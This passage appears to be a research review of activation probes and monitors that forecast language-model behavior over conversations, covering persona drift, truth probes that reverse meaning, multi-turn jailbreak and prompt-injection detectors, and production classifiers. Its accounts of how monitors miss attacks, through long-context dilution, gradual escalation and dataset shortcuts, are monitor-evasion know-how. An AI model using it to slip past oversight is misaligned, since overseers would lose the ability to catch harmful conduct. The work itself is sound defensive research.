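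The two experiments suggest that the tokens of the model's previous reply are a better place to measure its persona before generation than an average over the user's latest message, though this is an inference that neither paper tests. The user's tokens seem to carry little information about the model's current persona. The activations from the previous reply already exist when the user's message arrives, and the second experiment indicates that the model uses information stored in them.

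But the previous reply comes before the new message, so its activations contain nothing about a sudden change of subject. The last prompt token comes after the message and can draw on both the message and the earlier replies. The finding about the user's words may not apply to this token, since it isn't one of them. Emotion projections on Claude Sonnet 4.5 give some support for using it, because they predicted the reply's tone better there than at the end of the user's message.

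Before each reply, a monitor could therefore record the average projection over the previous reply and the projection at the last prompt token. A direct test would compare how well these two measurements and the average projection over the user's message predict the next reply in the same conversations. The first turn has no previous reply, so only the other two measurements are available there. All three depend on the axis keeping its meaning as the conversation goes on, and some directions do not.

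### What changing the projection can show

Lu and colleagues also tested whether position on the axis affects behavior, using a form of steering called activation capping. It leaves an activation alone if its projection is high enough, and otherwise raises the projection to a minimum τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1. If τ = 5, an activation with a projection of 3 onto v gets 2v added, which raises its projection to 5, while an activation with a projection of 7 stays unchanged.

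Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token in eight layers of Qwen and 16 layers of Llama, with the threshold τ set close to the average projection of the default assistant's replies. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the same research puts the reduction at roughly 50%. They chose the layers and threshold after comparing many settings on these tests, so the benefit on new attacks could be somewhat smaller. When they replayed their example conversations with the same user messages and capping turned on, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions.

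*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also found a causal effect, in nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with harmful requests in 51% of cases. Steering toward the assistant reduced this to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%. Steering away had an effect 2.1 percentage points larger with an axis built in the conversation's own language than with the English axis. The model's default projection onto the axis tended to be higher in languages with more training data, so an alarm threshold set in English could flag too many or too few conversations in another language.

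These experiments are good evidence that the direction affects behavior, but they don't measure how well a reading forecasts it. Capping corrects the activations at every token while the model writes, whereas a forecast relies on an earlier reading, and the projection can change after that. Around 40% of the harmful replies also remained under capping, even though it held the projection at or above the minimum in the capped layers. A normal projection therefore doesn't guarantee a harmless reply, at least when capping produced that projection.

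A direction can also have a large effect when researchers steer with it, yet vary too little in ordinary use to predict what the model will do. *Many Are My Names* gives an example using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many separate features. It identifies a group of features that shift a model between its assistant and role-play manner when used for steering. In the assistant setting, all but two of these features accounted for less than 1% of activation on average. A monitor that read one of these weakly active features in ordinary assistant conversations would get a value near zero almost all the time, whatever the model did next.

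## Replayed conversations in which a direction changes its meaning

A falling projection usually suggests that the model has changed, as in persona drift along the Assistant Axis, but it can also mean that the direction no longer represents the same thing. For example, a fixed probe for factual statements might give "sound cannot travel through a vacuum" a score of 2 at turn 1 and −2 at turn 20. The weights are the same and the statement is still true, so the relation between the score and truth has changed. A monitor that still uses high scores as a sign of truth would misclassify the statement at turn 20.

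### A probe for factual answers

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction changes its meaning during a conversation in Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. Because "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "yes". Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

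The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation on the answer token. They trained a logistic regression probe on the activations from 90% of the generic questions to tell true answers from false ones. Then they placed questions after longer conversations and applied the same probe without retraining it.

They summarized the results with a margin score:

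margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the true answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false one. The sum runs over all questions in a set. A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that false answers do. The scores in this example are invented:

| When | Question | Score of true answer | Score of false answer | Difference |
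|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Can sound cross a vacuum? | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| | Do chakras heal illness? | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| After the conversation | Can sound cross a vacuum? | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 |
| | Do chakras heal illness? | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The margin over both questions falls from 5.0 to 1.0 but stays positive, even though the probe now ranks the answers about chakras in the wrong order. Generic and topic-related questions therefore need separate margins.

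### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short prompt in which the user announces that it is opposite day. The model plays along and answers two example questions falsely, including whether the Earth is larger than the sun. The gap between the probe's scores for true and false answers to held-out science questions shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and both results appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

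Gemma's own answers also changed: it answered 99% of the general factual questions correctly in an empty conversation, but only 11.8% after the opposite-day prompt. The probe may therefore have learned which answer was appropriate instead of which was true. In an empty conversation, the appropriate answer is nearly always the true one, as it was for allies in Jayabahu's game.

Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe on data that included opposite-day versions of the generic questions, labeled by what is true, so the new probe had to rank true answers higher whether or not the model was supposed to invert them. They also chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified held-out generic questions within the conversations they were about to test, which made the probe more likely to work in those conversations.

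### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

They then tested the retrained probe on two conversations that Gemma had not written, inserting both into Gemma's context as if Gemma had given the replies. One was part of a published conversation in which another model discusses its own consciousness. The other was a role-play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

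| Questions | Preceding conversation | Gemma's accuracy | Probe's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | None | 99% | Positive |
| General facts | Consciousness | 95% | Positive |
| General facts | Chakras | 95% | Positive |
| Consciousness | None | 86.4% | Positive |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | None | 77.8% | Positive |
| Chakras | Chakras | 0% | Negative |

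The margin stayed positive for generic questions and became negative for questions about the topic. The chakras result is clearer than the one for machine consciousness, where people disagree about the right answers to some questions.

In every row, the sign of the margin matches the answers Gemma gave most often. The probe therefore failed to detect truth, but it might still have predicted what Gemma would say. However, it doesn't simply follow Gemma's answers, because training had made it robust to opposite day, when most of those answers were false.

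In the consciousness conversation, the true and false answers also both moved somewhat toward the "false" side. The margin cancels any shift the two answers share, but this shift would have affected a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold.

The reversals appeared as soon as the probe could read factuality reliably, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later layers, so the choice of layer doesn't explain them. Contrast-consistent search, a method that finds directions without labels, did no better. After the conversations, its directions often ranked topic-related answers worse than chance, and sometimes generic answers too.

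Replayed text could push a model into states that it would never reach in its own conversations. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies, and the margin again became negative. Model size seems to matter more than whether the replies are replayed. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, perhaps because that model makes less use of long contexts.

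### How quickly the reversal comes and goes

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was arguing, so the result of checking the probe at one message might not hold at the next.

Lampinen and colleagues also partly undid the chakras reversal by adding one exchange in which the user reveals that the model has been under evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions rose substantially but stayed below zero. The margin for generic questions fell, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly, so a lower margin doesn't always mean less accurate answers.

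Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilization inside the sun, presented as if the model had written it at the user's request, barely changed it, while one about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious had a larger effect. Lampinen and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. But the stories also differed from the conversations in subject and number of turns. A better comparison would present the same claims about chakras once as Gemma's own replies and once as a character's lines in a story.

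### Does this apply before generation?

All these margins come from activations on the answer token, where the experimenters had already written "Yes" or "No". A pre-generation probe has to predict which one the model will choose, so any conclusion about such probes from these margins is an inference.

Lampinen and colleagues ran one steering experiment on the token before the answer. They found a direction there that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Adding it in an empty conversation made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but adding it after the chakras conversation made "no" more likely. For the consciousness questions, adding it had a similar effect in both contexts. The experiment shows that adding the same direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, but not that a probe reading that direction would make reversed predictions.

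Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, read activations at the last prompt token in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt told the model to support or refute a statement, with or without a passage of context. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false completion from the activation before a true one. They then measured the angle between the difference vectors with and without the passage. The angle was near 90° in early layers and smallest in the middle layers, but never reached zero. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it.

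The angle measures how the passage changes the difference between being about to support a statement and being about to refute it. It doesn't isolate truth, because relabeling a true statement as false would reverse both difference vectors and leave the angle between them the same. The angle still matters for forecasting, because a probe trained without context may use a direction that fits less well once context is present.

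### A direction that follows changing preferences

A direction can also keep its relation to behavior while the behavior changes. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied which of two tasks a model chooses when it can do only one. They used 6,000 tasks, including math problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. They calculated a utility for each task from the model's choices, with higher utilities for tasks it chose more often. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activation at the token that ends the user's message, before the model replies.

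On held-out tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. Both probes did better than one trained on a separate model's vectors for the text. Short instructions about preferences also moved the predictions in the right direction. For example, telling the model "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese. Across such instructions, the changes in score correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices.

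The more demanding test was an evil persona, whose preferences had a correlation of −0.146 with those of the default assistant. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.243 with the evil persona's own utilities, whereas predictions that always matched the assistant's preferences would have had a negative correlation. Gilg and colleagues had trained the probe only on the assistant, so it must have picked up something that the two personas share. But its predictions explain only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, so it would often be wrong about individual tasks.

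Another comparison used 500 harmful requests and harmless versions of them. Under the default assistant, the harmful requests scored 4.52 points lower on average, but under the evil persona they scored 1.15 points higher. Scores from a probe on the separate text model did not reverse. The reversal was measured in Gemma at the end of a prefilled reply. At the end of the user's message, where a monitor could read activations before generation, the gap shrank under the evil persona but did not reverse.

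Gilg and colleagues found a clearer reversal before generation when they asked Gemma to say true and false statements and applied the preference probe at the end of the request. True statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones under the default assistant and 1.84 lower when the prompt described a compulsive liar. This is closer to a pre-generation test than the answer-token experiments, but the persona came from a prompt instead of developing over a conversation. Instructions to lie also reversed the text model's probe in a related test, so the prompt's wording may be enough to explain the result.

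The direction also affected Gemma's choices. Adding it to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other task raised the average probability of choosing the first task across six personas to about 95%, and doing the opposite lowered it to about 5%. In Qwen, steering had no comparable effect, and almost no preference information transferred between the default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. In the study's ICML 2026 abstract, the researchers called the representation "largely shared across personas". In a later version, they claim only that some preference information transfers between the prompted personas they tested.

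### What the current character treats as true or good

The factuality and preference results are compatible if a direction encodes what the current character treats as true or good. For example, a probe might give the more harmful of two tasks a low score when the model plays the assistant and a high score when it plays an evil persona. The score predicts the model's choice in both cases, even though its relationship to harm has reversed. Whether the direction has changed its meaning therefore depends on whether the scores are compared with the harmfulness of the tasks or with the model's choices.

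Similarly, the factuality probe may have come to represent what Gemma's character would assert about chakras, while its readings for generic facts stayed the same because the character had no reason to dispute them. This is an interpretation. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and did not identify how the representations change.

Role-play doesn't always reverse a truth probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They scored false claims that people of the period believed, for instance that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Under a system prompt, the model adopted the character's identity in every test, but the scores for these claims did not move into the range of true statements. The scores fell less than those for other false claims on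 the same subjects, so the role had some effect.

On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, even training on the character's replies raised the scores of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. By contrast, training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false claims denying or excusing historical atrocities by 0.28.

Sturgeon and colleagues placed the claims in the user's message, but they got similar results when they used the model's own turn. The token position therefore probably doesn't explain why their results differ from those of Lampinen and colleagues. The results may differ because Gemma's context contained many replies in which it had apparently made the claims itself, while a system prompt only describes a character. Applying both probes to the same conversations would help test this.

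### Changes in what models say and do

Models' stated beliefs also change without role-play instructions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a conversation or reading material, and asked again. They measured behavior separately by offering tools or actions that implied different positions, such as choosing a vegan restaurant.

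GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and in 72.7% of cases when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant information. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated position in 24.9% of cases after debate but its actions in 40%, so stated positions can understate how much a model's behavior has shifted. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long texts. Some changes may come from random sampling, although GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after doing web research.

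Stated beliefs tended to change in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A forecast could therefore stay accurate for a model's stated opinion but become inaccurate for its actions. For Grok 4, hiding the sentences most closely related to each political question did not consistently reduce the change in its answers, which suggests that the rest of the text also influenced them.

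Geng and colleagues show that the behavior a probe is meant to predict can change considerably within ten rounds. When it does, a probe trained to predict the model's current answer should change its prediction, while a probe for truth should not. The study did not record activations, so its results can't show whether any direction changed its meaning.

### Telling a changed state from a changed meaning

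A graph of scores over a conversation can't show which of the two explanations is right. Testing them requires cases with known labels at several turn depths. Researchers could copy a conversation at turns 0, 5, 10 and 20, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions, and add the same questions to each copy. For each question, they would record the fixed probe's scores and the answer the model gives on its own. They could also train a new probe at each depth and test it on questions it wasn't trained on.

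The invented AUROCs below show how the results for questions about the topic might differ. The first column shows how well the fixed probe ranks true answers above false ones, and the second shows how well it ranks the answers the model gives above those it rejects.

| Fixed probe, truth | Fixed probe, model's answers | New probe, truth | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | The direction has kept its meaning |
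| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | The direction follows the model's answers, and truth is still readable another way |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Another direction now carries the information |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A linear probe can no longer find the information |

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) did part of this with trivia questions. Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, averaging the activations over the answer tokens, and used the same probe after the user replied. When the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for whether the model's answer was correct fell from 0.85 to 0.65. But when Tran asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true", the AUROC was 0.85 before the user's argument and 0.86 after it, so the conversation had not removed the information about correctness.

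The fixed probe seemed to partly track whether the model kept its answer. When the user just asked again and the model repeated a mistake, the probe's estimated probability that the answer was correct rose by an average of 0.32. This result appeared on held-out questions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but not consistently for the four other models tested.

Training a new probe can help show whether information has been lost or its direction has changed. Jayabahu trained a probe on prompts that stated a secret bit, then applied it to prompts where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The original probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.28, while new probes trained on the second task reached 1.00. New probes can also mislead, as they did when Jayabahu retrained one for each system prompt. Their training data needs to include cases where the true answer differs from the one the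 model is supposed to give.

To forecast behavior, the probe needs labels at each turn that come from the model's next reply, or its reply several turns later, instead of the truth of a statement. If the probe still ranks cases well at turn 20, and both its scores and the frequency of the behavior have risen, the model's state has probably changed. If the same score now corresponds to a different frequency of the behavior, the relation between score and behavior has changed, and recalibration may correct for it.

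The labeled cases have to cover the subject of the conversation, because generic questions alone would have missed both of Gemma's reversals. Researchers should also run checks after any change of role, since a single exchange raised the chakras margin substantially. But asking a test question may itself change the role the model is playing, which Lampinen and colleagues could not rule out.

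## Multi-turn attack sets and production traffic

Testing a forecast over a long conversation requires labels for what the model does at each turn. The main collections of multi-turn attacks mostly lack such labels. They record the user's request or goal, so a probe trained on them learns to detect attacks, whether or not the attacks work.

In a multi-turn attack, the user spreads a harmful request over several messages or builds up to it. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a method called Crescendo, which escalates over a series of messages, none of which looks unsafe by itself. MHJ is a set of 537 multi-turn attacks that people wrote by hand. A detector that scores each message separately can miss these attacks.

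Like the lock probe in the earlier example, a probe that only detects attacks can seem to predict harmful replies. If 100 of 1,000 conversations are attacks and 20 of those attacks produce harmful replies, a perfect attack detector would have an AUROC of 0.96 for harmful replies, even though it can't distinguish the 20 successful attacks from the 80 failed ones.

### How far the activations travel

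In a multi-turn attack, an attacker may first build trust, then steer the conversation, and finally make a harmful request. In *Latent Adversarial Detection*, Kulkarni (2026) tested whether these shifts make the model's activations move further than they do in harmless conversations. Kulkarni calls this extra movement adversarial restlessness.

At each user message, Kulkarni gave the model the whole conversation so far and recorded the activation at the last token in one middle-to-late layer, so these are pre-generation readings. Five features describe the path from one reading to the next. If v_t is the activation at the user's message number t, they are:

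- drift: D_t = |v_t − v_{t−1}|
- cosine similarity: cos(v_t, v_{t−1})
- cumulative drift: C_t = D_2 + D_3 + … + D_t
- acceleration: D_t − D_{t−1}
- mean drift: C_t / (t − 1)

The first message has no earlier reading, so Kulkarni sets its features to 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The invented path below uses activations with only two numbers.

| Message | Activation | Drift | Cosine | Cumulative drift | Acceleration | Mean drift |
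|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | 4 | 0.6 | 12 | −1 | 4 |

The activation at the fourth message is the same as at the first, so a probe that reads only the current activation would give both messages the same score, although the cumulative drift has grown from 0 to 12.

Kulkarni's classifier, a set of 300 decision trees, uses the current activation and the five features to estimate the probability that a turn is adversarial. It flags a conversation if any turn scores above 0.5. To train and test it, Kulkarni had the language model Qwen3-235B write 1,922 conversations and label each turn as benign, pivoting (steering toward a harmful request) or adversarial. The harmless conversations cover similar subjects to the attacks, such as the security of power grids, so the classifier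 can't tell them apart by topic alone.

With Gemma 3 27B, a classifier using only the current activation detected 76.2% of the attacks in the 797 test conversations. Adding the five features raised this to 93.8%, and the classifier flagged 3.5% of harmless conversations. Separate classifiers for Gemma and three other models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, detected 89% to 96% of attacks.

The labels describe phases of a script rather than Gemma's behavior. Qwen wrote both sides of each conversation, and the models under study only read them. In one sample about cloud security, the first turn labeled adversarial is the assistant's refusal to explain how to avoid monitoring. Predicting that label correctly does not show whether Gemma would have refused.

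### Warnings before the harmful request

Kulkarni also measured how often the classifier flagged an attack before its first adversarial turn. In the original test conversations, which averaged 1.9 pivoting turns, it flagged 22% to 26% of attacks this early, depending on the model. In 329 new conversations, which averaged 6.7 pivoting turns, it flagged 66% to 83% this early, with an average lead of 1.2 to 1.6 turns.

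More turns give the classifier more chances to raise an alarm, but this explains little of the increase. In later tests it flagged about 2% of harmless turns, and at that rate only about 13% of conversations would have an alarm by chance within seven turns. The early alarms are still weak evidence of forecasting, because Kulkarni had labeled pivoting turns in the training data. The classifier may have detected steering already under way. That is enough to predict a harmful request in a script where steering always leads to one, but a real user might ask the same borderline questions and then stop.

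The features may also partly measure how long the conversation is. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the classifier's inputs because it made detection slightly worse and risked confusing length with intent. But cumulative drift divided by mean drift equals t − 1 (at message 4 in the example, 12/4 = 3), so the remaining features still determine the turn number. In the synthetic attacks, the first adversarial turn comes on average 81% of the way through, so a turn's position alone helps predict whether it is adversarial.

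Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position can matter a lot in prompt injection, a related kind of attack. The attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The usual test is whether a probe can distinguish moments just after the agent has read an injection from other moments in the same runs. Kale and Vishwanath reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test without activations, using seven numbers that described only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts.

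Kale and Vishwanath then built a clean twin of each attack: the same moment in the same task, without the injection. Probes trained in the usual way, on activations from the last token before the agent's reply, flagged a median of 80% of these twins across six models. After they added clean twins and harmless text in the injections' format to the training data, the figure fell to 17%. Both figures are for the applications used in training. Kulkarni suggests a similar control for multi-turn attacks, using harmless conversations matched by topic, but leaves it to future work.

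Kale and Vishwanath label each example by whether the agent has just read injected text. With the template behind most of their test cases, the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs, so most correct alarms were for attacks the agent would have ignored anyway. When they checked successful attacks separately, their probe caught a median of 95% with a threshold set on normal traffic. This is useful for a filter, but it doesn't show whether the probe scores successful attacks higher than failed ones.

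### Path length or current position

Kulkarni's path features aren't the only way to follow activations across turns. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, studied users who try to get private information, such as a diagnosis, from an agent that has access to it. They define the activation velocity at each turn as the change since the previous turn, a_t − a_{t−1}, and train a linear probe with weights w on these changes. Their cumulative score adds up the probe's output over all turns so far. The intermediate activations cancel out of this sum, leaving

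w·(a₁ − a₀) + w·(a₂ − a₁) + … + w·(a_t − a_{t−1}) = w·(a_t − a₀)

The score therefore depends only on the first and current activations. In the example path, the net change between the first and fourth messages is zero for any w, no matter how much the activations changed in between.

Das and Fioretto still report that no attack escaped their filter in 20-turn conversations with Qwen 2.5 32B, while Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that reads text, missed 65%. This suggests that path length isn't necessary for detecting such attacks. The evidence is limited because the set has only 1,600 turns and half of the conversations went into training. With so few test cases, a filter that normally misses several percent of attacks could easily have missed none here.

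They state that their label is the user's intent, and that a conversation counts as an attack even if the agent would never have revealed the secret. They aim to flag an attack no later than the turn at which information leaks, but a filter can do this without predicting a leak, by flagging every attack at the start. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which also concerns agents that leak secrets, evaluates its activation probe on single-turn attack prompts. It treats its separate set of 50 synthetic multi-turn conversations as preliminary evidence.

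### Conversations from another source

When Kulkarni's classifiers were trained only on the synthetic conversations, they wrongly flagged 99.1% of harmless conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of real chats that He and Jiralerspong also used. Real users often change the subject abruptly, which could produce long paths without any attack, but Kulkarni did not test this explanation.

Training on a mixture of sources removed most of the false alarms. The new training set combined 1,125 synthetic conversations, 1,200 from LMSYS and 300 from SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn attacks that use strategies such as role-play and changes of topic. On a test set drawn from the same three sources, the best classifier, for Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 89.4% of attacks with 2.4% false positives, though its results varied widely by source.

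| Source | Attacks in the test set | Detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 597 | 95.5% | 2.0% |
| LMSYS | 166 | 55.3% | 5.4% |
| SafeDialBench | 200 | 100% | (none in the set) |

The overall detection rate is high mainly because most of the attacks are synthetic. The classifier missed almost half of the attacks in the real conversations. The two false-positive rates average 4.6% when weighted by the number of harmless conversations, so the 2.4% may come from a slightly different version of the classifier.

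SafeDialBench contains only attacks, so a classifier could score 100% on it by recognizing the dataset's style. When Kulkarni left it out of training, detection on it fell to 0% for all four models. When Kulkarni left out LMSYS, the classifiers flagged every LMSYS conversation, harmful or not. Both results are consistent with the classifiers partly learning which datasets contain attacks.

The LMSYS labels come from OpenAI's moderation system, which marked individual messages as harmful. They therefore describe the content of a message, not a planned attack or the behavior of the models that Kulkarni probed. The classifiers also did worse on longer LMSYS conversations, detecting 53% to 58% of attacks in those of up to ten turns but only 31% to 42% in those of more than 20. Kulkarni suggests that long harmless conversations also accumulate a lot of drift, which makes the attacks stand out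 less.

The classifiers didn't transfer between models either. Kulkarni trained versions on only the five path features, since different models' activations aren't directly comparable, and tested each one on the other models. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 50%, compared with 63% to 73% on the model they were trained on. Flagging every conversation would give an F1 of 70%, because 54% of the test conversations are attacks. If Kulkarni computed F1 per conversation, the five features alone were barely useful even within one model. They caught 87% to 93% of attacks but also flagged 57% to 74% of harmless conversations. Adding the activations removed most of those false alarms.

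Some of that precision could come from text features that the activations happen to contain. A classifier based on word frequencies caught 95% of the attacks in the mixed test set but flagged 59% of the harmless conversations, far more than any of the activation classifiers. A stronger text classifier might do much better. Kulkarni had three frontier language models label a sample of the synthetic conversations from the text alone, and their agreement with the original labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.66 to 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

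Thresholds can fail in the same way as classifiers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines a harmful-prompt probe with a threshold meant to block 1% of a general collection of instructions. At that threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. It also separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.79, so its score partly reflected where a prompt came from.

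Updating the model can cause a similar problem even if the users stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), ordinary updates changed the false-positive rate of an unchanged probe while its AUROC stayed almost constant. AUROC doesn't change when all the scores shift together relative to the threshold. Resetting the threshold using a trusted set of harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target.

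More training data helps most when it covers the kinds of conversation the probe will be used on. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) compares probes for three properties of a conversation, including whether it is high-stakes and whether it is harmful. Within one kind of conversation, probes for all three properties learned at about the same speed. They differed in how well training on one kind of conversation transferred to another. Transfer was almost complete for the high-stakes probes and weaker for the harmfulness probes.

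### Short requests in long prompts

Length causes another kind of shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind built for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the input. Each label records whether the input contains an attack, and almost never depends on Gemini's reply. The exception is a set of disguised requests, for which an automated grader checked that the model's response was harmful, to make sure the disguise hadn't made the request innocent. The set therefore contains no refused requests for comparison.

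The researchers trained most of the probes on short inputs and a few multi-turn ones. They tested the probes on longer inputs, made by inserting a harmful request into a large amount of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of attacks missed by three probes and by Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier, along with false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

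| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.3% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 19.7% |

The mean linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so harmless text dilutes a harmful request. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5. With 1,000 tokens it is −0.75, and with 900,000 it is almost exactly −1, which is the average for a prompt with no harmful request.

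An attention probe instead takes a weighted average and learns to give suspicious tokens more weight. This delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each token of the request has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request makes up 98% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 5% in a 900,000-token prompt.

The selected probe computes the weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens and then takes the highest value:

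m_t = (α_{t−9}s_{t−9} + … + α_t s_t) / (α_{t−9} + … + α_t)

score = the largest m_t in the prompt

Here s_j is the score of token j and α_j is its weight. In the example, a window inside the request has an average of 4 however much code surrounds the request, so distant text no longer dilutes the signal.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, since a longer prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. A prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 90,000 separate ten-token windows. If each window independently had a one in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold by accident, 59% of harmless prompts of that length would trigger an alarm. Averaging within each window helps because it reduces the effect of a single odd token. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. A variant that used the highest-scoring single tokens caught all the long-context attacks but flagged 44% of the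 harmless prompts.

The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. A long-context attack contains one complete request for the probe to find. In a multi-turn attack, much of the evidence may be in how several messages fit together, but a ten-token window covers only part of one message. Results from an attention probe trained on long contexts support this distinction. Long-context training reduced the share of long-context attacks missed to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost, but the probe still missed 29% of the multi-turn attacks.

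Activations in a late message can reflect earlier messages, so a probe may be able to learn to use that information. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones, so the probe had little opportunity to learn this. Greater sensitivity alone doesn't solve the problem, since a linear probe with a moving average missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. The attacks in this test eventually become explicit, so attacks that never state their aim could be even harder to detect.

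### Probes on live traffic

Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so most of what a lightweight probe flags will be harmless, and developers usually add a second check. Google DeepMind combined its probe with a language-model classifier in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Only prompts with scores in between go to the language model.

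The researchers used an error rate that weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave the lowest error, although the error bars are wide. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how accurate the deployed probes are on live traffic.

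Anthropic published some figures from live traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all layers throughout each exchange. When its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system blocks it.

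The system ran on production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the escalations. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. This is a reasonable approximation if nearly all traffic is harmless, but it doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

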